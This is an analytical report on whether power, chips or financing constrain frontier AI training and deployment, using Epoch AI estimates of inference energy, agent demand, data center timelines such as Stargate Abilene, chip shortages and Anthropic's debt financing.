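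Buying extra compute at short notice has already tightened the link. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of this was under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, so the squeeze may be temporary, but it will last longer if the new data centers wait a long time for power.

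The objection also depends on money being the limit on compute next year. If a lab can't get enough electricity for the chips it can already afford, losing some revenue won't reduce its compute unless the loss is large enough to make money the tighter limit. Restricting customers therefore does the least harm to research when the power shortage is most severe.

Revenue also depends on research. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that compared less well with OpenAI's. If that is right, a lab that cut research to protect its customers could soon have lost some of them. This is the best commercial argument for reserving a minimum amount of computing for research, and it explains why a finance chief would defend one.

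### If a government reserved the power

A government could give training far more priority than any company would. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a thought experiment for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) imagined the United States pooling most of the country's AI chips in a single project by the end of 2027. The project would spend about $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo program at its peak. Berg and Ho did not recommend or predict such a project.

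They estimated that the project could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s and use them for one training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days. That is about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3 and 2,000 times a run of 10^26 FLOP. Much of the gain would come from pooling compute, which would give the project four to five times as much as the largest existing project even without extra power. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, combining just the five leading labs would have given 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI had.

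Berg and Ho estimated that the full run would need 7.4 GW of power. American companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas plants in 2027. Equipping the project would cost around $8 billion. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first, the project could get turbines before other buyers. It could also take over the output of existing power plants near a large site. Expanding the planned Abilene data center to 7.4 GW this way would take around 2% of Texas's generating capacity. Berg and Ho concluded that chips would limit the project before electricity did.

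The 7.4 GW figure is probably too low. Berg and Ho seem to have reduced the power to match their assumed 40% utilization, but a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power. The formula used earlier for a single run gives about 32 GW for 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization on GB200 racks, or 16 GW on chips twice as efficient. Sixteen gigawatts is nearly twice the capacity of the new gas plants, though only about 3% of what the United States generates on average. A government determined to have the run could find that much, but with a noticeable effect on other users.

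The chips would be harder to give up. Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents was nearly all American AI compute, so for 100 days there would be hardly any left for customers or for the experiments researchers would need. Before a run hundreds of times larger than any previous one, a lab would normally train a series of smaller models to find out what goes wrong as the scale increases. Berg and Ho think the time this preparation takes may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. Those tests have to be run one after another, so reserving more electricity for the final run would not speed them up.

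## How a power limit reaches users and slows adoption

A lab that runs short of power can run fewer chips, so its models handle fewer tokens, the pieces of text they read and write. The lab can then raise prices, tighten usage limits or move some users to a smaller model, and some people and companies use AI less than they otherwise would. How much less depends on what they use it for. A chatbot prompt takes very little electricity, while a programmer who works with AI agents all day uses as much electricity as thousands of prompts.

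Electricity accounts for very little of what users pay for AI. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the energy used by each kind of token and applied the estimates to logs of Claude Code sessions. The result was 1,300 watt-hours on a median day, for $15 to $20 worth of tokens, according to Please Engage's *I'm Not Sweating My AI Energy Usage* (2026). That much electricity costs 13 cents at the average American industrial price. If the price tripled, the extra 25 cents would add less than 2% to the bill. A power shortage therefore affects users mostly by limiting how many chips a lab can run.

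### How many prompts a gigawatt can answer

Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model. A 1 GW site running at full power uses 24 GWh a day, so it can answer

24 billion Wh ÷ 0.6 Wh = 40 billion prompts a day.

That would be 40 prompts a day for each of the roughly 1 billion people who used ChatGPT every week in June 2026. The real number would be lower because people send more prompts in the afternoon than at four in the morning. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average, the site can serve only 20 billion prompts a day without making anyone wait.

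Even so, light use needs little power. If a billion people each sent ten prompts a day, they would use an average of 0.25 GW. If all 8 billion people did so, they would use 2 GW, or 4 GW with enough spare capacity for the busiest hour. According to Ostrovsky, more than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, so most people who use AI are light users.

According to OpenAI's own figures, about half of its 1.9 GW went to inference in 2025. That is roughly 1 watt for each weekly ChatGPT user, and the same power also served its business customers and everyone who ran its agents.

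### Why agents decide whether capacity is short

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs, checking the results and trying again. Each step is a new request to the model, usually with a long record of the earlier steps attached. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published energy estimates, puts a programmer's day with coding agents at 2,150 Wh, with a range of 1,200 to 5,900 Wh. That is about 3,600 times Ostrovsky's figure for a chatbot prompt.

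The table shows how much of each use 1 GW can support if demand is even throughout the day. The first row uses Ostrovsky's figure. The GPT-5 figure comes from an estimate that *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites for a prompt with 10,000 input tokens and a lot of reasoning. The rest are from *TokWatt*.

| Use | Energy | Daily number from 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot prompt | 0.6 Wh | 40 billion |
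| One generated image | 1.2 Wh | 20 billion |
| Longer chatbot answer | 2.3 Wh | 10 billion |
| Long, difficult GPT-5 prompt | 33.8 Wh | 710 million |
| One task delegated to an agent | 150 Wh | 160 million |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 Wh | 75 million |
| One programmer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 11 million |

The figures for agents are much less certain than those for chatbots. *TokWatt* has 33 estimates for a short chatbot answer but only two for a programmer's day, and its range for a single coding session is 41 to 1,200 Wh. Still, other evidence supports the order of magnitude. Couch's 1,300 Wh is near the bottom of the range for a day's work. Bai and colleagues (2026), cited in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, found that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot interaction. In *TokWatt*, a coding session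 uses about 940 times as much energy as a short answer.

A small number of people can therefore account for most of the load. Ten million programmers would use 21.5 GWh a day at the *TokWatt* rate, more than three times as much as a billion people sending ten prompts each. If all of the roughly 100 million US knowledge workers used agents as much as these programmers, they would need about 9 GW on average. If all that use fell within the same eight hours, the load would be 27 GW, nearly as much as all the world's AI chips combined needed at the end of 2025.

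Agents already account for most of the work at some companies. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions have come to dominate commercial inference traffic since late 2025, and that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026. According to Skeptical Science, 97% of Anthropic API use follows patterns typical of automation.

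### How many tokens the world can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compared the number of tokens existing chips could produce with the number people might want. It modeled a case in which every GB200 and GB300 chip Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 served Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. It calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data, then adjusted the results to match 111 real test runs. Each request had 1,000 tokens of output, but the length of the input varied.

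A chip can produce fewer answers when inputs are longer, because it has to process the whole input before it starts writing and then reread the stored results for every token it writes. Increasing the input from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 cuts the possible output by a factor of 40, from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million. For the shortest requests, one rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second. At 196 kilowatts of facility power per rack, a 1,000-token answer uses 0.14 Wh for the shortest requests and about 5.4 Wh for the longest input.

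These energy figures are optimistic because they are based on racks that are always full and a model smaller than the best closed models. The GPT-5 estimate in the earlier table is far higher, even though it is for a request about the same size as Epoch AI's shortest one.

Demand is harder to estimate. About 30 million people develop software for a living, and 47% of developers in a mid-2025 survey by the website Stack Overflow used AI every day. Meta's employees were each using the equivalent of about 1 million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi. If every developer who used AI daily matched Meta's rate, they would use about 200 million tokens a second in total. At Apple's limit, they would use about 4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that demand grows about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity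 to meet it grows 3.4-fold, so the ratio of capacity to demand would fall by a factor of 2.9 each year.

| Input per request | Possible supply, tokens per second | Shortage begins if demand starts at 0.2 billion | Shortage begins if demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | after 4.3 years | after 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | after 3.2 years | after 4 to 5 months |
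| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | after 10 months | at once |

Agents with long inputs would thus run out of capacity well before anything else, counting from early 2026. However, the upper estimate of demand assumes that every developer reaches Apple's spending cap. The tenfold growth figure comes from total token counts at Google and across the industry, which include an unknown number of tokens from small, cheap models.

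The supply figures are also rough. Epoch AI left out other chips, which hold about 60% of the world's AI computing power, but it assumed that labs would use none of the chips it counted for research. If the missing chips were equally good at inference and half of all capacity went to R&D, the supply for users would be 25% larger than in the table. Agents also resend much of the same material at every step. In tests by Quilici and colleagues, servers could reuse stored results for more than 95% of it, but Epoch AI treated every request as new, so the true limit for agents is probably higher than 500 million tokens a second.

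Capacity has since grown faster than Epoch AI projected in May. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with a new index of how well each chip runs agents. Global capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. If capacity keeps growing at 4.6 times a year and demand at ten times, the shortage for 25,000-token requests begins after about six months instead of four to five, still assuming the higher demand. Avoiding the shortage at that rate of supply growth would require demand to grow more slowly.

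### Whether there will be work for all the agents

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study from October 2026, raises the opposite possibility, that there may soon be more agents than anyone wants. It estimates how many chips manufacturers could ship from 2025 through 2027, given the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, and multiplies that number by how many agents each chip could run at once.

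Stewart (2026) estimates in *The Epoch Brief* that those chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on the most capable models. Working around the clock, the agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. The comparison of hours doesn't account for the quality of the agents' work or for their speed, which is often much higher than people's.

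Labs would not offer all of this capacity to customers. If 20% of it earned revenue, as Li and Bye assume in one calculation, the most capable agents would provide as many hours as 28 to 144 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the US. A power shortage would lower this estimate, because it counts chips that manufacturers can ship, and Li and Bye warn that construction could delay their use. If a third of the chips had no electricity, the range would fall to 19 to 96 million.

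Whether customers would notice the loss depends on demand. At current prices, the 20% would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices would have to fall by 62% to 81%, or much of the capacity would stand idle. In that situation, a delayed grid connection would hurt the owner of the chips but hardly slow adoption.

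The forecasts from May and October are compatible if the average price of a token halves each year, since token use can then grow tenfold a year while revenue grows fivefold. At a low enough price, customers may want all the tokens that the chips can produce. In that case, a power shortage would keep the price of tokens higher for longer.

### How efficiency loosens the limit

A fixed amount of electricity runs more agents every year. While OpenAI's electrical power was tripling each year, its computing power grew faster, about fourfold, because the newer chips were more efficient, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The improvement is larger for inference because inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that inference can improve much faster than a chip's arithmetic speed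 suggests.

In Li's figures, agent capacity grows 4.6 times in a year and compute grows 2.6 times, so each unit of compute could do roughly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If each watt also provides 40% more compute, it supports roughly 2.5 times as much agent work. A company with no new power could therefore more than double the number of agents it runs in a year, but only by replacing all its chips. In practice it would replace only some of them and grow more slowly.

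Fast growth shortens the delay from a one-time loss of power. If a shortage removes 20% of the capacity for agents but capacity still grows 4.6-fold a year, it reaches any given level about 53 days late. Losing half the capacity delays it by five and a half months. Slower growth does more damage. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, it would be less than a third as large after two years.

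Better models and software save energy too. According to Stewart, Roodman and Emberson found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. Electricity per task has probably fallen less, since cost also depends on chip prices and profit margins. But many tasks that need a top model this year will run on a small one next year, so a power limit is unlikely to take away what users already have.

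Energy savings also create new demand. Suppose better software cuts the electricity a programmer's agents use in a day from 2,150 Wh to 430 Wh. One gigawatt can then support 56 million programmers instead of 11 million. If each programmer responds by running five times as many agents, one gigawatt again supports only 11 million. Economists call this a rebound effect. Ostrovsky notes that larger models and growing demand have so far outweighed gains in efficiency, and that data centers' power needs have roughly doubled every year.

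If a site's power supply is fixed, a rebound in demand cannot increase the site's electricity use. Once the chips are busy all day, further demand raises token prices or leads the lab to ration tokens. Customers may then see little of the savings from better software until more capacity opens.

The newest abilities are the most exposed to a power limit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* explains that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible largely by letting a model use longer outputs. Each user who wants such a task done has to pay for the longer output, whereas all users share the cost of training. The cost of the same task then falls quickly, but by then the best models can do harder tasks that take even more tokens.

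### What else holds adoption back

The 10% test from the first section also applies to adoption. Suppose labs had chips waiting and got 10% more power tomorrow. A programmer who hits a usage limit every afternoon would run more agents that day. But a company that hasn't decided how to use agents would change nothing, and most companies are closer to this case.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They find only small effects so far on jobs and on productivity across the economy. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

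Weak returns could result from the shortage, if companies use AI lightly because good agents are expensive. For some uses this is surely true. But a free chatbot costs a company nothing to try, and 1,300 Wh of agent work a day costs $15 to $20, a small part of a programmer's daily pay. If cost were the main obstacle, we would expect companies to hold back mainly on work where mistakes do little harm and an employee's time isn't worth much. The Federal Reserve paper instead finds light use across most of the economy.

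Model quality is a more likely obstacle to adoption for many jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its capabilities index. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*. A research institute's work is harder than most office work, so other employers might be easier to satisfy. More electricity for serving the same models would not have changed the result. More electricity could help only indirectly, by giving labs more compute to develop better models.

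Companies also have to reorganize before agents are very useful. A company that wants an agent to handle invoices must give it access to the accounts, decide which payments a person has to approve, and settle who is responsible when the agent pays the wrong supplier. It may also have to clean up records that employees could interpret but an agent can't. Carollo and colleagues describe AI as a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity for many years and leads to further innovations in the industries that use it. A slow start would be normal for such a technology even with unlimited power.

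In some ways, workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, conducted with the polling firm Ipsos, in which one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. Stewart adds that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Light use evidently kept spreading while heavy users complained about limits.

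Software development is the clearest case of limited capacity holding people back. *Ways to think about token pricing* (Evans, July 2026) attributes the shortage in the first half of that year to sudden demand from this one use. OpenAI's researchers have easy access to coding agents, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that their usage, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. No group can sustain that growth for long, and AI researchers are unusually good at finding work for agents, but their example suggests that many programmers elsewhere would use agents far more if they could.

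Some of this demand is not worth much. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* describes "tokenmaxxing", in which technology workers compete to use the most tokens. If a shortage raised prices, this use would probably disappear first, with little loss of productivity. A fall in token use can therefore overstate the harm to adoption.

Evans calls the shortage transitory because companies are spending a trillion dollars or more on data centers and efficiency keeps improving. But those data centers can relieve the shortage only once they have electricity, and demand could spread beyond programmers in the meantime. If one in five American knowledge workers used agents as heavily as programmers do in *TokWatt*, their agents would need 1.8 GW on average, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. So far, power seems a minor obstacle to adoption in most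 of the economy, but it could become a major one if agents become good enough for ordinary office work before enough new data centers open.

### What users would notice

Users would see different things depending on whether capacity is short and for whom.

| Situation | Chatbot users | Agent users |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity exceeds demand | Better free models, few limits | Falling prices and generous limits |
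| Capacity is short for agents only | Little change, or a smaller model at busy times | Limits at peak hours, higher prices for the best models, discounts at night |
| Capacity is short for everyone | Message limits and slow or failed answers | Rationing even for customers who would pay more |

The first half of 2026 mostly matched the second row. Anthropic lowered its limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Developers also complained about blocked third-party tools, which the AI policy expert Lennart Heim discussed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage the largest models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones, which will soon match what the large ones can do today.

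Ordinary users also had some disruption. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the Claude website was fully available 98.92% of the time over 30 days, leaving almost eight hours of problems. Claude Code was fully available 99.68% of the time, leaving a little over two hours. Alderson blames a shortage of compute, but software faults also cause outages.

A lab could choose to make chatbot users bear much more of a shortage. Suppose a lab serves a billion people who each send ten chatbot prompts a day, and ten million programmers who use agents, and it loses 10% of its capacity. It can leave the chatbot unchanged by cutting agent use by 13%. If it protects the programmers, who pay far more, it has to cut the energy for chatbot prompts by 46%. It could probably do that without turning many people away, by giving them a smaller model and shorter answers. A shortage that began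 with agents would then make the free chatbot slightly worse for a billion people.

Users can't tell from any of these signs whether power is the cause. They would face the same usage limits if a lab had too few chips or reserved more of them for research. Discounts at night don't settle the question either, since most people work during the day and chips would be less busy at night anyway. Evidence from data centers could settle it by showing whether chips are unused for lack of electricity or powered halls are empty for lack of chips.

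## Whether power has delayed the frontier so far, compared with chips and money

A shortage of electricity, chips or money would leave a lab with less computing than it wants, but each should produce different signs in warehouses, on building sites and in the dates of new models. Many of the people who describe these signs have something to gain, so it helps to work out what each explanation predicts before reading their accounts.

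### What each explanation predicts

If power is the binding constraint, chips arrive before there is electricity to run them, so some sit in storage. Finished data halls wait for a power connection, and large projects open late because a substation or gas plant isn't ready. If chips are the constraint, powered halls stand partly empty until more chips arrive. If money is the constraint, builders give up projects even though they could have gotten both the chips and the power.

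A shortage of power, chips or money may limit either training or deployment. If it limits training, labs shrink their runs, or new models appear less often and improve by less. Customers run into usage limits and outages if it limits deployment, but new models keep arriving.

| Explanation | What we should see | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Power is short | Idle chips, finished halls without current, late projects | Late construction or faulty cooling |
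| Chips are short | Rising rents for chips, and powered halls standing empty | A power shortage also raises rents |
| Money is short | Canceled projects, much higher interest rates | Lower forecasts of demand |
| Training suffers | Smaller runs, slower progress | Better algorithms also allow smaller runs |
| Deployment suffers | Usage limits and outages while releases continue | A sudden rise in demand |

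Some of these signs don't appear when labs plan well, because a lab that expects a power shortage orders fewer chips. Fast growth doesn't rule out a delay either, because capacity might have grown faster with more electricity.

### What executives have said

Elon Musk predicted in February 2024 that by 2025 companies would not be able to find enough electricity to run all their chips. That April, Mark Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Meta would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy.

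The best-known statement came from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in a podcast interview around November 1, 2025. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he said that a company that couldn't build fast enough near power might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* omitted the "might" and reported that Microsoft had such chips. That reading is probably right, since Nadella added that this was "my problem today". But he said he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power, and a shortage of those can come from slow construction as well as from a slow utility.

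Nadella's remark is the closest thing to direct evidence that power was the constraint, because it describes a company in Alder's position, with chips and nowhere to run them. He did not say how many chips were waiting or for how long. He was answering a question about whether the industry might soon have too much compute, and a shortage of power would worry Microsoft's investors less than a shortage of customers.

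Microsoft was soon running many more chips. In mid-October 2025, its data center near Atlanta had the equivalent of about 370,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Atlanta and its sister site in Wisconsin together had the equivalent of about 1.2 million by mid-June 2026. If some of Microsoft's chips lacked power in November 2025, most of them probably got it within months.

A cloud company's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal in the spring of 2026 that "the power that's available through 2026 is already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). This means a newcomer would have had trouble finding power, but companies that had reserved it could still use it. The executive's company rents out computing and benefits when customers expect a shortage, because they sign longer contracts.

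Epoch AI suggests that many companies complain about power, even if it delays them only by months, because getting it is a nuisance and they want governments and utilities to make it cheaper.

### Late projects

Several large American data center projects due in 2026, involving companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, were likely to miss their deadlines by more than three months, according to a Financial Times investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The Financial Times used satellite data from SynMax, which saw signs of possible delay at 40% of sites. The causes included regulation, late equipment, and shortages of labor, materials, and utility power. The companies denied that they were behind schedule.

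OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of power. Its developer, Crusoe, built a gas plant on site to avoid waiting for the grid. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the data company Cleanview, reports that the first two buildings took 12 months, the fastest Cleanview has measured. During the first winter, however, problems with power and cooling equipment shut the site down for days at a time. Crusoe planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they opened in late May or June.

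Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that a 1 GW substation looked nearly complete in satellite images by mid-January. In late March, the gas plant and both buildings looked complete too, but the buildings were not yet in full operation. So the electrical equipment seems to have been in place about two months before the chips were running. Satellite images can't show whether a substation is live or a gas plant runs reliably, so power may still have caused the delay. But installing and testing 100,000 chips takes time even without power problems. Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to fill the first building, which holds half that many.

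The delay did not last. Oracle, which owns the chips, said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1. The whole site would then have 824 MW of IT power before the end of 2026, in line with the completion date Epoch AI gave in April.

Meanwhile, Amazon was building a site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, on grid power. Construction began around the same time as in Abilene, and New Carlisle passed 1 GW of facility power in March 2026, when it had five times Abilene's capacity. Cleanview concludes that the first gigawatt data center ran on grid power. Cleanview sells research on data centers with their own power plants, but its dates agree fairly well with Epoch AI's. OpenAI may well have lost time to power problems in Abilene, but the delay gave Anthropic an advantage rather than holding back both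 labs.

Power was also one reported reason OpenAI and Oracle canceled a plan to expand Abilene to about 2 GW. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* cites delays in the power supply. In the article, OpenAI's head of compute, Sachin Katti, says the company chose to put the capacity elsewhere. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* adds trouble with financing and a change in OpenAI's demand forecasts. Microsoft then took over a 900 MW project next to the site, so the location was evidently still worth having for a company with a different schedule or more money.

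The other Stargate sites are at a much earlier stage. The table shows their status in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Capacities are total facility power.

| Site | Planned capacity | Main source of power | State in April 2026 | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid | 0.3 GW running | End of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | On-site gas | First building getting its roof | End of 2028 |
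| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Foundations | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly new generation and storage built by the developer | Steel frame and part of a roof | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 70% solar, wind and batteries | Foundations | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Local utility, with batteries | Foundations | End of 2028 |
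| Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 0.3 GW | Probably grid | Some land cleared | Unknown |

Five of the seven Stargate sites are due at the end of 2028, so it is too early to tell from Stargate whether gigawatt sites with their own power plants open on time. In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked the gas pipeline for the site there. If this delays the site, power will clearly have held up a frontier lab's capacity, though the delay would affect the models of 2029 rather than those of 2026.

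### The largest sites and the expected lull

The growth of the largest sites suggests that power has not been a severe constraint, since such a constraint should affect them most. The record for IT power at one site rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 1,037 MW in October 2026. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the six records set by June 2026 and found that they grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7.

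A pause may follow. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Its September figures partly supersede that forecast, because they show Colossus 2 itself growing from 946 MW to 1,531 MW by late February 2027. With similar chips, the site would then have the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s, close to the 1.9 million that the trend implies for that date. If the expansion is on time, the pause will last about eight months instead of more than a year.

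Epoch AI expects three sites to set new power records between January and May 2028, each with only about half the power the trend predicts. A trend line fitted to the projected sites alone grows by a factor of just 1.5 a year. Epoch AI nevertheless says it is unclear whether growth will slow, because there are only six past records and its estimates of power and dates are rough.

Epoch AI doesn't attribute the projected slowdown to power, and there are other explanations. It generally counts a planned site only after construction has started, and *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a site that will set a record in late 2028 may not be on the list yet. Changed assumptions about chips explain another part of the slowdown. In October, Epoch AI cut its forecast for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from the equivalent of 3.7 million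 H100s to 2.3 million. *AI data centers updates* shows that the cut came from new assumptions about which chips the site will use, with no change to the site's power.

Companies are also spreading their capacity across more sites. From October 19 to November 5, 2026, Epoch AI recorded expansions at five American sites that added 592 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 724,000 H100s, about two-thirds of Colossus 2. Epoch AI assigns each stage a single date, though the work itself took longer than those 18 days. Total capacity can therefore grow quickly while the record for the largest single site stays the same. A shortage of places that can supply more than 2 GW could explain this pattern, as could companies not wanting to depend on one town.

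These data may understate the delay that Nadella described. Epoch AI says it often dates a building's opening to 150 days after its roof is completed, or later if cooling or power equipment is missing. A hall that had all its equipment but no electricity from the utility could therefore count as open.

For training, the lull matters little at present. Colossus 2 has enough chips for more than fifty runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

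### Chips and memory

Chipmakers can't meet demand either. Quartz (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that "it will be a long time before we can meet customer demand". Wei said the shortage extended to TSMC's suppliers. All About Industries lists high-bandwidth memory among the scarce parts, along with the interposers and substrates that connect memory and processors inside a package. Wei has little reason to exaggerate the shortage, since that would encourage customers to look elsewhere, although high demand does help TSMC when it sets prices.

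Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Backlist, a site that collects Epoch's posts. The increase is consistent with a memory shortage, but newer chips also carry more memory, which would raise the share even at constant prices.

A shortage of either chips or powered space could explain the rise in chip rental prices in early 2026. A count of how much powered space was waiting for chips would be better evidence, but no public count exists, and the companies that own such space have no reason to advertise it.

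Some companies can also be short of power while others are short of chips. In November 2025, Microsoft had more chips than powered halls, while TSMC's other customers were waiting for chips. Surplus chips don't readily move to companies with empty powered halls, because companies order chips long in advance for particular buildings and Microsoft would not want to help a competitor. Both shortages can then reduce the world's AI computing, and 10% more of either chips or power would raise it somewhat.

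Paying a premium can often get a site its power sooner, but only a handful of factories can make advanced chips or their memory, and a new one takes years to build. The chip shortage is therefore probably harder for the industry as a whole to escape, as Dylan Patel argued in March 2026, even if power more often delays individual sites.

### Money

A lab might have access to chips and power but be unable to pay for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines this possibility using the example of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion.

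By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify almost $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors had committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. They had lent another $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power at five sites. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support to the data centers.

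Lenders charged a higher interest rate on the debt that Broadcom does not support. The largest portion of the supported debt, $24 billion, carries a rate of 5.75%. Another $4.5 billion has no such support and carries 8.5%, partly because its holders are the last to be repaid. Paying the higher rate on the $24 billion would cost Anthropic an extra $660 million a year, not much more than the value a 1 GW site loses in one idle month. Whether investors would have lent that much without Broadcom matters more than the rate. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term.

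Anthropic may not be typical. Its revenue reached an annual rate of more than $47 billion by May 2026, which made later lenders much more comfortable. A panel held by The Information, with executives from the smaller cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, treated capital as the primary bottleneck. These companies have to borrow to grow, so they see the problem differently from Microsoft. Even the richest builders have less financial slack than before. Epoch AI found in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

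Anthropic's deals also show how labs use money to cope with scarce power. The deals rely on several developers that already control sites with large grid connections, permits and equipment, so work can proceed at five sites in parallel. The financing gave Anthropic access to these grid connections but did not create them. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, capacity grew from 42 MW to 210 MW by the end of October.

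### The 2024 forecast of what would bind first

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. Power was the limit most likely to be reached first, followed by chips.

| Limit | What would be available by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
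|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Shortest possible time for each training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The latency limit exists because each training step must finish before the next begins, and signals take time to pass through the model's layers and between chips. Beyond a certain size, a run would take too long no matter how many chips a lab had.

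The forecast for power has turned out too low. Epoch AI started from 3 GW of capacity at North American AI data centers at the end of 2023 and assumed growth of about 47% a year, which implies 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. By then, the world's AI chips needed about 30 GW, mostly in the United States. That figure includes cooling and some chips not yet in service, but even after a generous correction, the real figure is about twice the forecast. New Carlisle also reached the low end of the forecast range for a single campus almost four years early.

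The supply of chips has grown quickly as well. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that total tripled every year, it would in 2027 pass 100 million, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for training alone. Data has limited training less than many people feared, partly because models now generate much of their own training material.

Training runs have grown less than the study expected. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The lowest limit in the table is 20 times higher, and the lowest latency limit is 6,000 times higher. No known run has therefore been large enough to show whether power or chips would stop it first. A larger, undisclosed run may have taken place since.

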